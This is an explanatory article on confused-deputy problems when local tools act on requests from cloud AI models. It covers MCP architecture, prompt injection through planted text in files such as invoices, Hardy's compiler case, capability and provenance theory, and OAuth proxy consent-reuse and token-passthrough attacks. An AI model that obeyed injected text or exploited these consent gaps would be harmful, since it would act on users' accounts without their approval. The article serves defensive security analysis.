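# Confused deputies on the personal computer: when trusted local tools carry out requests relayed by cloud AI

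## How a request from a cloud model reaches a program on a personal computer

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on a request which that authority does not cover, because it cannot identify whom it is acting for. Authority here means what a program can do, such as write a file, run a command or read a mailbox. A deputy is any program that uses its authority on behalf of others, as much ordinary software does. The standard example, from the programmer Norm Hardy, is a 1970s compiler that overwrote billing records.

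The same problem now arises on personal computers, because people install software that acts for an AI model on a provider's servers. The model has no direct access to anyone's disk. A cloud agent is a model that chooses actions for other software to perform in this way. The person talks to the model through a client application, such as a desktop chat program. A local tool server, which is a program on the person's own computer, often performs the action, such as opening a file, when an AI application requests it. The originator of a request is the party whose wish or text gave rise to it, however many programs passed it on.

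These programs mostly communicate over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets AI applications discover and call outside tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times the level at the start of the year. Developers and automated builds make these downloads, so they are a poor guide to the number of people involved. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also listed over 950 MCP servers in its directory and said millions of people use them daily. Tool calls are growing faster than downloads. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reported that calls from ChatGPT users in August reached 98 times their January level, but gave no absolute number. None of these figures separates servers on personal computers from servers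 on the internet.

### The parts of MCP

In MCP, the client application is called the "host". For each server it connects to, the host creates a small component, confusingly named a "client", that communicates only with that server. Servers offer tools, which are functions the model can call, along with data and reusable templates. A server may run on the same computer as the host or on a remote one.

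The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) gives the host nearly all the responsibility for security. The host enforces policies, handles consent and keeps the full conversation. Servers should be very easy to build, and they should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another. This protects privacy, since a person who installs a weather tool does not want it reading their correspondence. But it also makes it harder to establish who asked for what, because the program that acts on the files has, by design, not seen the person's request.

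### One request, from the keyboard to the disk

Suppose a person has installed Claude Desktop and a local server for working with files, following the Model Context Protocol guide to local servers. The settings list the folders the server may use, and the application starts the server whenever it launches. The application collects the names and descriptions of the server's tools and makes them available to the model. The person then types "summarise the invoices in this folder".

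The client application receives that sentence from the keyboard of a logged-in computer and holds a session with the provider under a particular account. It has no other information about the sender, so it cannot distinguish the person who logged in from a colleague who sat down at the unlocked machine.

The application sends the sentence to the provider's servers, together with the earlier conversation and the tool descriptions. It also sends a credential so the provider can identify the account. The model receives its input as text.

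The model cannot open a file, so it produces a structured request that names a tool and the values to give it, in this case to list the folder. The application intercepts this request, routes it to the right server and later adds the result to the conversation, as the Model Context Protocol architecture guide describes. The application has good evidence about the immediate sender, because the request arrived as a reply to its own message to the provider. It has much weaker evidence about the reason for the request, because a tool call does not identify which sentence the model read that led to it.

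The application can also ask the person for approval at this point. In the guide's example, Claude Desktop does so before every file operation. However, MCP leaves consent to the host, so the number of prompts depends on the application and its settings. A prompt that shows the proposed action also may not show what led to it.

Next the request goes to the local tool server. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, requires every request to carry the protocol version and a list of the features the client supports. A tool call adds the tool's name and input values. The client should normally include its own name and version too, but the protocol does not verify these self-reported details. Under the specification, they are for display, logging and debugging, and should not be used for security decisions. The core protocol has no field for the request's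 originator. Extensions can add fields, and a request may carry tracing identifiers, which let engineers follow a call through several programs to diagnose faults. These identifiers record part of the request's provenance, meaning where it came from and through whom it passed, but the specification gives them no role in deciding whether to carry out the request.

The server also cannot fill the gap by looking at what came before. Since the July revision MCP has been stateless, so each request must contain everything the server needs to process it. A server must not treat an open connection as a single conversation, because the client may mix unrelated requests on it. Before that revision, client and server began with a handshake and could keep a session. The Model Context Protocol (2026) post announcing the change also says that a server may put a question to the person only while it is processing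 a request from the client, so that every question traces back to something the person "(or their agent)" started. Since the agent may have started it, the rule does not establish whether the request was the person's idea.

Finally, the server calls the operating system to list the folder and read the files. The operating system checks the account the server runs under, which is the person's own. The guide warns that the server can therefore perform any file operation the person could perform by hand. The server applies a narrower limit to itself through its list of permitted folders. If the account has permission to read a file, the operating system lets the server open it, whether the instruction began with the person, the model or somebody else.

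The file contents then return along the same path into the conversation, and the model issues its next call. A folder of ten invoices could take eleven calls, one for the listing and one for each file. The model generates all of these calls from a single sentence in which the person named only the folder.

### Child processes, HTTP and access tokens

How much a local server can establish about the sending program depends on how the two connect. MCP has two standard ways.

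In one arrangement, the client application starts the server as a child process, a program that another program launches and communicates with directly. The two exchange messages over private input and output streams. Such a server typically has one client, and the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends this arrangement for local servers because it limits access to that client. The connection still doesn't identify the originator of a request, but it gives reasonable grounds for assuming which program is on the other end. The server reads any password or key it needs for an outside service from its environment, the settings in place when it started, and uses the same one for every request it receives over the stream.

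In the other arrangement, the server is an independent process that accepts messages over HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. Many clients can connect to it. Remote servers work this way, and a server on a personal computer can too, by listening at a local address. Any program on the machine that can reach the address can try to send it a message, so the sender's identity is uncertain. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) page requires servers to check which website a browser request comes from. It also strongly recommends that local servers listen only on the computer's internal address and authenticate all connections. The specification's word for these two measures is "should", which allows exceptions, so a developer can leave authentication out without breaking an absolute rule.

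Authentication over HTTP usually relies on an access token, a string that a server accepts as evidence that its holder may use certain functions. Most are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. MCP's authorisation rules, covered in a later section, forbid a server to accept tokens issued for some other service. The server can learn from a valid token which account granted access and how far that access extends, but not why a particular request arrived when it did.

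### When the text in a file becomes the request

Suppose the person wants a summary of the invoices, but one came from a stranger who included a passage addressed to any AI system that might read it. If the model treats the passage as an instruction, it may request some other action, and the client application will route that request as usual. This is prompt injection, in which a model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction.

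The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as part of a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but language models offer no equivalent separation. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as explaining that inside the model there is no "data" and no "instruction", and "there is only ever 'next token'". A token is the small unit of text that a model predicts. The agency therefore thinks complete prevention may never be possible. Developers do try to detect injected text, mark off the data, or train models to prioritize real instructions, and NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* acknowledges this as an active area of research. It objects that all of these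 methods try to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that does not make one, and recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead.

That advice shifts attention from what the model reads to the authority behind it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, takes a similar but more precise position. It separates the record of who holds authority and who passed it to whom from the record of where content came from and where it can flow. A folder of invoices appears in the first as something the person has authorised the agent to read, and in the second as a source of text from people who have no authority. In an injection, the agent follows instructions in that text using the person's authority. The review proposes consulting both records whenever an agent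 calls a tool, but on the path described above, the local tool server receives neither.

### Browser extensions and origin

A browser extension is another local deputy, and often a powerful one, because people are signed in to their mail, bank and work accounts in the browser. Duo's *Message Passing and Security Considerations in Chrome Extensions* explains that an extension has two main components. Content scripts run in the context of web pages, while a background script runs for longer and can keep information from one page to the next. According to Chrome for Developers' *Content scripts*, content scripts can read and change the pages a person visits. They can also exchange messages with the rest of the extension, which lets them use browser functions that they cannot call directly. A message from a content script is therefore a request to a more privileged program.

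Browsers decide which site a script belongs to by its origin, the combination of scheme (such as https), host name and port in the web address. A page at one origin ordinarily cannot read the contents of a page at another. Content scripts complicate this slightly because they work on the page but run by default in an "isolated world", a separate script environment that keeps their variables and the page's from interfering. Developers sometimes place a script in the page's own environment instead, and the browser then treats it much like the page's own code.

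Browsers attach an Origin header to many requests, including those sent to an HTTP server on the same computer. The header is useful because it identifies the site a script belongs to, but it does not show who wrote each script running there or whether the person clicked anything. It also helps little against programs other than browsers, which can omit it or set it to any value.

Extensions can also receive messages from web pages and other extensions, and a developer can list which ones are allowed to make contact. If the developer lists none, every other extension can connect but no web page can, according to Chrome for Developers. A developer who has thought only about hostile websites could easily miss that default.

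### Sender, account and originator

Three facts about a message are easy to confuse: which program sent it, which account is signed in, and whose wish it expresses. In the invoice example, they differ as follows.

| Situation | Program that contacts the tool server | Account whose permissions apply | Originator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person asks for a summary | Client application | The person's | The person |
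| Text in an invoice leads the model to request something else | Client application | The person's | Whoever wrote the text |
| Another program on the computer contacts the server over HTTP | That program | The person's | Whoever controls that program |

The account is the same in every row, so checking it cannot tell the cases apart. Checking the sending program would expose the unknown local program, provided that a program cannot pass the check by giving a false name. It would not catch the invoice case, where the expected application sends a properly formed request under the right account. Surapani and colleagues similarly distinguish authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request, from authorisation, which decides whether the request is allowed. An agent can prove its identity and still lack the person's permission for what it is about to do.

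Four questions follow from this, and each of the later cases has to answer them:

1. Whose authority was used?
2. Who chose the action or its target?
3. What evidence about the originator reached the program that acted?
4. What did that program check?

The last two questions need separate answers because a program may ignore evidence it receives, or may check everything it receives and still have no evidence about the originator. The harmless request shows the second problem. The server used the permissions of the person's account. The person chose the folder, and the model chose which files to open and in what order. The server received no evidence about the originator except that its usual client application had sent the call. The server checked that the files were inside the permitted folders, and the application had first asked the person to approve each operation.

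## The compiler that overwrote the billing records

The name "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short paper about an incident around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls his account "nearly true" because he changed some details he considered inessential. By 1988 he was senior architect at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system used the remedy the paper recommends, so he had a commercial interest in the conclusion. Readers can still check most of the argument, since it depends on how the permissions worked.

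Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into a form the computer can execute. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. A customer could name a file to receive debugging output, which helps programmers find mistakes. Tymshare's staff had also set the compiler up to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX, whose name was fixed in the compiler's code. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own directory.

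The company kept its billing information in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for its debugging output. The operating system allowed the compiler to open BILL for writing because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output replaced the billing information. Hardy does not say why the user did this.

### Every permission check passed

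No component broke a rule. The user was entitled to run the compiler, the compiler accepted a file name as its designers intended, and the operating system applied the compiler's licence correctly. The authority to write the file came from that licence, but the user chose the file. The name arrived through an option meant for the user's choice, which was good evidence that the user had chosen it, but the compiler's request to the operating system contained only the name. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, regardless of whether the user did.

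Hardy traces the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority. While it ran, the compiler had its user's authority, which let it write to files in that user's directories. It also had authority from the licence. It was supposed to use the licence for statistics and the user's authority for debugging output, but it had no way to indicate to the operating system which one applied.

### The repairs that failed or spread

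Hardy first considers having the compiler inspect the file name. It could refuse any file in another directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse files in SYSX, but the programmers wrote the debugging code before that name existed, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and the staff would have to update the compiler whenever they added one.

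The debugging code was correct when the programmers wrote it. It became unsafe when the staff granted the licence, although nobody had changed the code. To notice the danger, they would have had to check every case where the compiler wrote a file. Hardy adds that even then the right fix would not have been clear.

Each new operating system rule that let programs open more files made previously secure programs vulnerable, and each new restriction broke programs that had legitimate needs. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, he needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

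A narrower licence covering only STAT would have saved the billing records, but a user could still have destroyed the statistics by naming STAT as the debugging file. Hardy warns anyone attempting a solution without capabilities to remember the STAT file. Access control lists, which record who may use each file, have the same weakness. The compiler has to be on STAT's list to do its job, so the check succeeds no matter who chose the file name.

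Tymshare's engineers fixed the compiler by adding a system call (a request that a program makes to the operating system) that let it "switch hats" between its two authorities. The compiler could then open STAT under its licence and the debugging file under the user's authority, so a user who named BILL would get an error. Other programs were harder to fix because some needed more than two authorities, and some authorities had nothing to do with files. Hardy says that ways to generalise the call were not obvious and that the changes affected many parts of the system. He doesn't describe these other programs, so it is hard to judge how serious the difficulty was.

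### One capability for each file

Hardy's preferred remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. In this design the compiler permanently holds a capability for STAT, and the user supplies another for the debugging file when starting the compiler. The compiler writes statistics through the first and debugging output through the second, and handles no file names.

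A user who cannot write to BILL cannot make the debugging output overwrite it, because they have no capability for BILL to give the compiler, and typing the file's name is not enough. STAT is also safe, because the debugging code uses only the capability the user supplied, even though the compiler holds its own capability for STAT. The operating system no longer has to work out on whose behalf the compiler is writing, because users can pass on only the capabilities they hold.

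Hardy and his colleagues had feared that capabilities would take up most of a system's storage, but they found that their systems were usually smaller than comparable ones based on access lists, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. Hardy is less encouraging about adding capabilities to a conventional system, since in some attempts the combined disadvantages had outweighed the gains.

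Even so, programmers can use part of the idea on ordinary computers. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, describes a Unix version in which the program that launches the compiler opens the debugging file and passes the compiler a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file. The launcher has only the user's authority, so any attempt it makes to open the billing file fails before the compiler is involved.

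### Ambient authority and designation

Miller, Yee and Shapiro generalised Hardy's argument in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003). They use "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. In their example, a Unix program asks to open a file by giving the file's name and the operation to perform, and the request succeeds or fails according to the account the program runs under. The program presents no credential, so it cannot specify which of its permissions to use. The local file server in the invoice example works the same way.

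The paper also distinguishes designation (identifying a resource) from authorisation (permission to use it). At Tymshare, the user designated BILL and the licence authorised the write. Miller and colleagues argue that when a system passes designation and authorisation separately, recombining them is likely to produce confused deputies. Hardy's maxim, which Habitat Chronicles (2017) repeats in an introduction to capabilities, is not to separate designation from authority.

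Eliminating ambient authority is the weaker of two requirements in the paper. If the compiler has a ring of keys, one for each file it may write to, and has to choose a key each time, it can keep the key for its own records apart from the key the user gave it. But a badly written compiler might try every key until one opens the file the user named, and it would still be a confused deputy. Miller and colleagues therefore say that a deputy must keep track of what each key is for, as if it labeled each one on receiving it.

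The stronger requirement is that nobody can refer to a resource without also having authority over it. A request for BILL must then include permission to write to BILL. This also rules out ambient authority, because identifying a resource also selects the authority to use. Access control lists cannot meet the requirement because they rely on names that anyone can use. In *Object Capabilities*, Heiser (2025) retells the compiler story for university students under the stronger rule. Alice asks a compiler to write its output over a log file that only the compiler may write to, but she fails because she has no capability for the log and so cannot name it.

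### What Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved

Miller and colleagues argue informally that one common kind of confused deputy attack, in which an attacker designates a resource that the attacker isn't allowed to use, "simply cannot occur" when designation and authority are inseparable. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk set out to test the wider idea that capabilities prevent all confused deputy attacks. They gave what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from such attacks.

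They work with a small programming language in which each block of code runs for some party. Every memory location *r* has an owner, *O(r)*, and an ordering ranks the parties by authority. Code running for a party *P* may write to *r* only if *P ≥ O(r)*. The attacker can fill a gap in the program with any code that runs at the attacker's own level of authority. The rest of the program includes the deputy, which has more authority than the attacker.

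A program is free from confused deputy attacks if, whatever code the attacker runs, at least one of two conditions holds for every location the attacker wants to change:

1. The location ends up with the same value whatever other code the attacker might have run.
2. The attacker could have written the final value there directly.

The attacker has no influence over the location if the first condition holds, and does not need a deputy if the second does. Hardy's compiler meets neither condition under ordinary access control, because the contents of BILL depend on what the user does and the user cannot write to BILL.

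Rajani and colleagues then apply capability rules, which prevent code from obtaining a reference unless it has the authority to write through it. They show that these rules stop the compiler attack from any starting state of memory, as Hardy had argued. But they also give three short programs in which an attack still succeeds. In the first, the deputy copies an attacker-controlled value into a protected location that the attacker did not choose. They compare this to SQL injection through a web server. In the second, the deputy writes one of two numbers to a protected location, depending on a true-or-false value that the attacker controls. In the third, memory that the attacker can write to already contains a reference to a protected location. The attacker cannot use this reference, but the deputy reads it and writes the attacker's value through it.

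In all three programs, the deputy has the capability before the attacker acts. Capabilities prevent attacks in which the attacker supplies a reference to the target, but they do not control how other people's data influences the deputy's use of a reference it already holds.

The paper does prove that capabilities are sufficient if neither the deputy's code nor the initial memory contains a reference to a location that the attacker wants to change but cannot write to. The deputy then never holds authority that the attacker could exploit. Rajani and colleagues call these restrictions "extremely strong" and say they make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

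Hardy's compiler would not meet those conditions without an exception, because it permanently holds a capability for STAT. Its statistics also depend on the code that users give it, so users legitimately influence a file they cannot write to. Rajani and colleagues discuss the same problem with a compiler that calculates a bill from the user's code. They let a programmer mark a block of code as "endorsed", meaning that it deliberately acts on someone else's input, and the definition then excludes that block. This is a sensible way to allow useful programs, but the proofs provide no assurance about the endorsed code, so the programmer has to make sure it is correct.

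### Tracking where values came from

Their alternative is to track provenance. The system labels each value with a level of authority no higher than that of any party whose data helped produce it. Before the deputy writes to a protected location, the system checks both the label and the deputy's permission. If a less trusted party influenced the value or the choice of location, the write fails unless the code is endorsed.

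Rajani and colleagues analyse two versions. The first has less overhead and follows values as the program reads and copies them. They prove that it prevents attacks under slightly weaker conditions than capabilities need. The restriction on the deputy's code remains, but memory that the attacker can write to may now contain references to protected locations. The fuller version also tracks branching, so when a program chooses between two actions based on an untrusted value, whatever it then writes counts as untrusted too. They prove that this version prevents confused deputy attacks in every program in their language, with no restrictions on the program's code or initial memory. The exception for endorsed code still applies.

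This adds work while the program runs and causes some unnecessary refusals. The last row of this table describes a program with no attacker.

| What the program does | Capabilities | Provenance of copied values | Full provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes to a protected file that the attacker designated | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Copies the attacker's value into a protected location | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
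| Uses the attacker's true-or-false value to decide what to write | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Finds a protected reference in memory the attacker can write to, and uses it | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Makes a harmless choice based on less trusted data | Allowed | Allowed | Stopped |

Capabilities also cause unnecessary refusals. If the deputy only ever writes the number 1 to a protected location, no attacker can influence the result. Yet the paper's capability rules halt the program if an attacker's code even tries to obtain a forbidden reference, while full provenance tracking lets the program finish.

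### How far the two sides disagree

The dispute is narrower than it appears. Miller and colleagues had already written that removing ambient authority does not guarantee that a deputy will never be confused, and their strongest claim covers only attacks in which the attacker designates the target. When Karp (2026), in *Confused deputy*, asked a mailing list whether anyone had proved such attacks impossible in capability systems, Miller replied that the 2003 argument was precise but not formal, and that it applied to deputies that use only capabilities to designate things. He called this a severe restriction that many normal deputies would not satisfy, though he thought most of them would be safe anyway. Another participant, William Leslie, pointed out that a programmer can bring the problem back by storing a deputy's capabilities in a table and letting the client pick one, because the client's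 choice then works much like a file name.

The remaining disagreement is partly about definitions. Karp described a confused deputy as one that uses its permissions on a resource that somebody else designated. By that definition, a deputy that writes an attacker's value to a location the deputy chose has a different fault. Rajani and colleagues count it as a confused deputy because the attacker has still changed something that only the deputy had permission to change.

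The broader definition is more useful for cloud agents. In the invoice case, the stranger influences how the model uses tools the person has already connected, without giving it a capability. The model therefore resembles the programs that capabilities fail to stop much more than it resembles Hardy's compiler. David C, who wrote the NCSC's post on prompt injection, recommends that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This simple rule is similar to the one Rajani and colleagues formalised. A later section covers capability systems built for AI agents, some of which also label data.

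Hardy's compiler also helps explain why David C thinks developers can fix a classical confused deputy but not a language model. One part of the compiler's code wrote statistics and another wrote debugging output, and the programmers had decided in advance which file each part was for. The only thing missing was a way to pass that information to the operating system. With two capabilities, the compiler would use each one for the same purpose on every run, whatever the user typed. A language model has no fixed code that assigns each capability to a purpose, so how it uses each one depends on whatever text it has received.

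## An MCP proxy that reuses consent given to someone else

The Model Context Protocol's security guidance uses "confused deputy" for a specific problem that doesn't involve a language model. A person allows an application to use their online account through an MCP server. Somebody else's application then gets the same access, because the online service has recorded that the person approved the server, and the server doesn't identify the application it is acting for.

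### A normal sign-in

MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a desktop chat program's first request to a remote MCP server fails because it carries no access token. The chat program then uses the server's reply to find an authorisation server, which signs people in and issues tokens.

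The chat program opens the authorisation server's page in the person's browser and identifies itself with a client identifier. The person signs in and approves access. The authorisation server then sends the browser to the chat program's return address with an authorisation code. The chat program exchanges the code for an access token, which it attaches to every later request.

Before the sign-in, the chat program also creates a one-time secret and sends the authorisation server only a value derived from it. The program must produce the secret to redeem the code, so a code is useless to someone who merely intercepts it, as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues explain in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026). This shows that the program redeeming the code is the one that began the sign-in, but the consent screen is supposed to establish whether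 the person wanted that program to begin it.

### One identity for every client

Suppose the MCP server is a proxy, which passes the work on to an outside service such as an online calendar. The chat program is then an OAuth client of the proxy, and the proxy is an OAuth client of the calendar service. If the calendar service has no way for new programs to register automatically, the proxy's operator registers once and the proxy presents the same client identifier in every sign-in. If twenty applications connect through the proxy, they all appear to the calendar service as one client.

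After the person first approves the proxy, the calendar service may store a cookie in their browser, a small piece of data that the browser returns on later visits, so that the service doesn't have to ask again. This is harmless when one identifier stands for one program, but here the cookie records consent for the proxy, regardless of which application the person was using.

An attacker can therefore register an application with the proxy and persuade the person to follow a link that starts a sign-in for that application. The calendar service finds the cookie and skips its consent screen. The attacker's application receives a code that it can exchange for a token to use the proxy. The attacker can then use the calendar through the proxy as that person, without the person approving anything new.

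The guidance lists four conditions, all of which must hold:

- The proxy uses a fixed client identifier at the outside service.
- The proxy lets clients register automatically.
- The outside service stores a consent cookie after the first approval.
- The proxy does not ask the person to approve each client.

A fixed identifier, automatic registration and a consent cookie are all ordinary design choices, so the missing approval is the fault to repair.

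As with Hardy's compiler, every check succeeded. The calendar service received the proxy's identifier and a cookie from the person's own browser, both genuine, and confirmed that the person had approved that identifier. The attack used the access that the person had given the proxy, but the attacker chose which application would benefit from it.

Developers can fix this problem with conventional programming. The attacker's application had registered with the proxy under a separate identifier, so the proxy could have asked the person about that application before contacting the calendar service. In the malicious invoice case, by contrast, the local tool server received no evidence that the request came from a stranger's text.

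### Consent recorded for each client

The guidance requires the proxy to keep a list of the clients each person has approved and to check it before sending anyone to the outside service. If a client is not on the list, the proxy must show its own consent page with the client's name, the access it wants at the outside service and the address that will receive the tokens. The proxy must prevent other websites from embedding this page or submitting the approval on the person's behalf.

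A proxy may keep these decisions in a cookie, but the cookie has to identify the specific client. If it records only that the person consented, the original fault recurs one step earlier, and consent given to one client can be reused for another.

When the browser returns from the outside service, the proxy also needs to confirm that it is completing a sign-in the person approved. To do this, it compares a random, single-use value with the copy it stored in advance. The guidance forbids the proxy from setting the matching cookie in the browser until the person has approved the client. If the proxy sets it sooner, an attacker can skip the consent page and still pass the comparison.

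Cloudflare, which hosts MCP servers for developers, gives its customers much the same instruction. Because any client can register itself, developers must use the consent page to ask users whether that particular client may act for them. Cloudflare's software secures the exchange, and the developer's code displays the page. That division seems sensible because the security checks are easy to get wrong, but a badly worded page could still leave people unsure what they are approving.

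These concerns came partly from faults in working products. In *When MCP Meets OAuth*, the security company Obsidian Security says it reported flaws in July and August 2025 that let an attacker take over an account after one click, and that vendors fixed them in late September. The Model Context Protocol added explicit guidance on the risks that November.

Consent pages offer limited protection because a client that registers itself supplies its own name, and an attacker could choose a familiar one. The address receiving the tokens is better evidence of the client's identity, if the person knows which address to expect.

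### Forwarding a token unchanged

The guidance also connects confused deputies with "token passthrough", in which an MCP server accepts a token without checking that it was issued for that server, then forwards it unchanged to another service. In the calendar example, the chat program would already have a token for the calendar service and would give it to the MCP server. Developers may be tempted to allow this because they don't have to arrange a second sign-in.

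The calendar service then receives a valid token but cannot identify which program sent it. It may wrongly treat the token as belonging to the MCP server, or as one the MCP server has already checked. Its logs may attribute the request to a source and identity other than the MCP server that forwarded it. If the MCP server cannot read a token that another organisation issued, it cannot distinguish its own clients either. Investigators would have no reliable way to match the calendar service's logs with the MCP server's.

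Passthrough also weakens controls that depend on knowing the caller, such as limits on how many requests a client may send. If a server forwards tokens without checking them, someone with a stolen token can use the server as a relay to steal data.

The Model Context Protocol's November 2025 authorisation rules therefore allow a server to accept only tokens issued for it, and forbid it to pass on any others. When a client requests a token, it must name the MCP server it intends to use, so that the authorisation server can tie the token to that MCP server. The client must do this even if the authorisation server does not support the feature.

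The July 2026 revision keeps the ban. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires an MCP server that needs an outside service to use a separate token issued by that service's own authorisation server. The calendar service can then correctly identify the MCP server as its immediate caller. But this makes the MCP server a client of the outside service, and if it uses one fixed identifier for everybody, it needs consent for each of its own clients. The new token also need not identify the chat program or the originator. A later section covers tokens that name both a person and the program acting for them.

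### The rules from 2024 to July 2026

MCP began as a way to connect models to local tools, and its first version did not require authentication for remote servers. The table draws on Zhou and colleagues for the history up to November 2025 and on the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement for July 2026.

| Revision | Main changes to authorisation |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No required authentication for remote servers |
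| March 2025 | Rules based on OAuth 2.1, with automatic client registration recommended |
| June 2025 | A standard way to find a server's authorisation server, and tokens tied to one MCP server |
| November 2025 | Client metadata documents preferred, with automatic registration as a fallback |
| July 2026 | Issuer checks, credentials tied to their issuer, automatic registration deprecated, sessions removed |

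Authorisation is still optional in MCP. A server that supports it over HTTP should follow MCP's rules for it, but a developer can comply with MCP and publish a server that anyone may use.

#### Client metadata documents

With automatic registration, an application sends a description of itself to an authorisation server and receives an identifier in return. With a client metadata document, the developer instead publishes the description at a web address, and that address serves as the client's identifier everywhere. The description includes the client's name and its permitted return addresses.

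When a sign-in begins, the authorisation server fetches the document. It checks that the document gives its own web address as the identifier and lists the return address used in the request. A stranger who uses a well-known company's identifier therefore cannot have the code sent to their own website. The Model Context Protocol's proposal for these documents bases trust on the client's web domain.

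That works less well for software on a personal computer. A desktop program often receives the code at an address on the same machine, where another program could listen at that address and claim the desktop program's identifier. The July rules state that metadata documents cannot prevent this impersonation by themselves. The rules require authorisation servers to display the host name of the return address and recommend an extra warning when that address is local. Authorisation servers may also require further evidence of the client's identity.

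A client can use a cryptographic key to prove its identity, but the rules leave this to the client's developer. Zhou and colleagues point out that programs on people's own machines cannot reliably keep a shared secret, because whoever controls the machine can extract it. An authorisation server can therefore confirm what a domain has published about a client without confirming that the program making the request is that client.

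Metadata documents do not remove the need for per-client consent either. An attacker can publish an accurate document at their own domain, which would identify the application correctly without showing that the person had approved it. Automatic registration, the older method, also remains in use, and according to the security guidance, the proxy attack still applies wherever a proxy supports it. MCP's deprecation policy keeps deprecated features for at least twelve months, and its November 2026 release plan schedules revisions for March and September, so the earliest regular revision that could drop automatic registration is September 2027.

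#### Checking who issued a code

A client that uses several MCP servers may have to interact with several authorisation servers. In a mix-up attack, an attacker who controls one of these authorisation servers tricks the client into confusing it with an honest one and sending the attacker a code or token that the honest server issued.

*RFC 9207*, by Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett, specifies a countermeasure in which the authorisation server includes its own identifier in its reply. Since July, MCP clients have had to compare that identifier with the one they recorded before opening the browser, and reject the reply if the two differ. However, the authorisation server only "should" include the identifier. If it neither sends one nor advertises that it will, the client may proceed without the check. The maintainers allowed this because some authorisation servers do not yet send identifiers, and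 expect a later revision to require them.

The July rules also tie a client's registered credentials to the authorisation server that issued them. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) forbids a client from presenting those credentials to another authorisation server, and requires a client that registered automatically to register again if an MCP server changes its authorisation server. Metadata documents are exempt because the client's web address is meant to work with any authorisation server. Both July measures protect the client from dealing with the wrong authorisation server, but they give the MCP server no more information about why a request arrived.

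#### After sessions

MCP no longer has sessions, so a server that needs to link requests creates a "handle", such as a shopping basket number, which the model includes as an ordinary input in later calls. The release announcement reports that this works better than hidden session state because the model can read the handle and pass it between tools.

A handle that passes through a model's text can also end up with someone else, so the security guidance forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity. It recommends that servers store the handle with the user's identity, taken from a verified token, and refuse it from any other user.

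In Miller and colleagues' terms, the handle designates the basket and the token authorises its use, so the server has to match the two correctly. The recommended check separates one person's baskets from another's, but it does not distinguish between two agents working for the same person, or between an agent following that person's wishes and one following instructions in a document.

### What a server can learn from a request

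None of these revisions added a field for the originator to the core protocol. A server that receives tokens issued for its own use may be able to identify the account and tell its registered clients apart. But the client name and version in each request are still unverified, even when the client has completed a full OAuth sign-in.

The July revision added two headers to HTTP requests, which give the type of request and the name of the tool. They let a gateway, a program that filters traffic on its way to a server, apply rules without opening the message. For example, an organisation could use them to block a tool that deletes records. The headers don't identify who wanted the action.

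A server can also ask for confirmation in the middle of a call. It returns a question, and the client repeats the original request with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company quoted in the release announcement, wants to use this before creating a project that costs money or running a query that would delete data. This could prevent many mistakes. But the answer comes from the client, so the server has to trust that the client showed the question to a person and reported the reply accurately.

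In a company, the employer may give consent instead of the employee. An MCP extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization lets an organisation grant access through its identity provider, the system that manages employees' accounts. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, employees' servers are then connected when they first log in, with no separate OAuth sign-in for each application. This spares employees a series of consent screens that they might approve without reading. It also means a valid token may reflect a decision the employer made before the employee asked for anything.

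### How remote servers authenticate in practice

To find out what developers do in practice, Zhou and colleagues searched two catalogues of internet-connected machines for signs of MCP servers. They found 28,715 candidate addresses and sent each an MCP greeting, and 7,973 responded correctly. Two researchers reviewed a random sample of 100 and found one false positive.

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
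|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The figure for servers without authentication probably overstates the risk. Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of these servers, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One, however, was a company's customer database intended for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

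The researchers then looked for flaws in the OAuth servers. They kept the 1,118 that advertised automatic registration, since they could not test the others at scale, and discarded duplicates, broken servers and those behind company access controls. This left 119, about 5% of the OAuth servers they had found. All 119 had at least one flaw, and together they had 325. Flaws in automatic registration affected 96.6% of the 119 servers.

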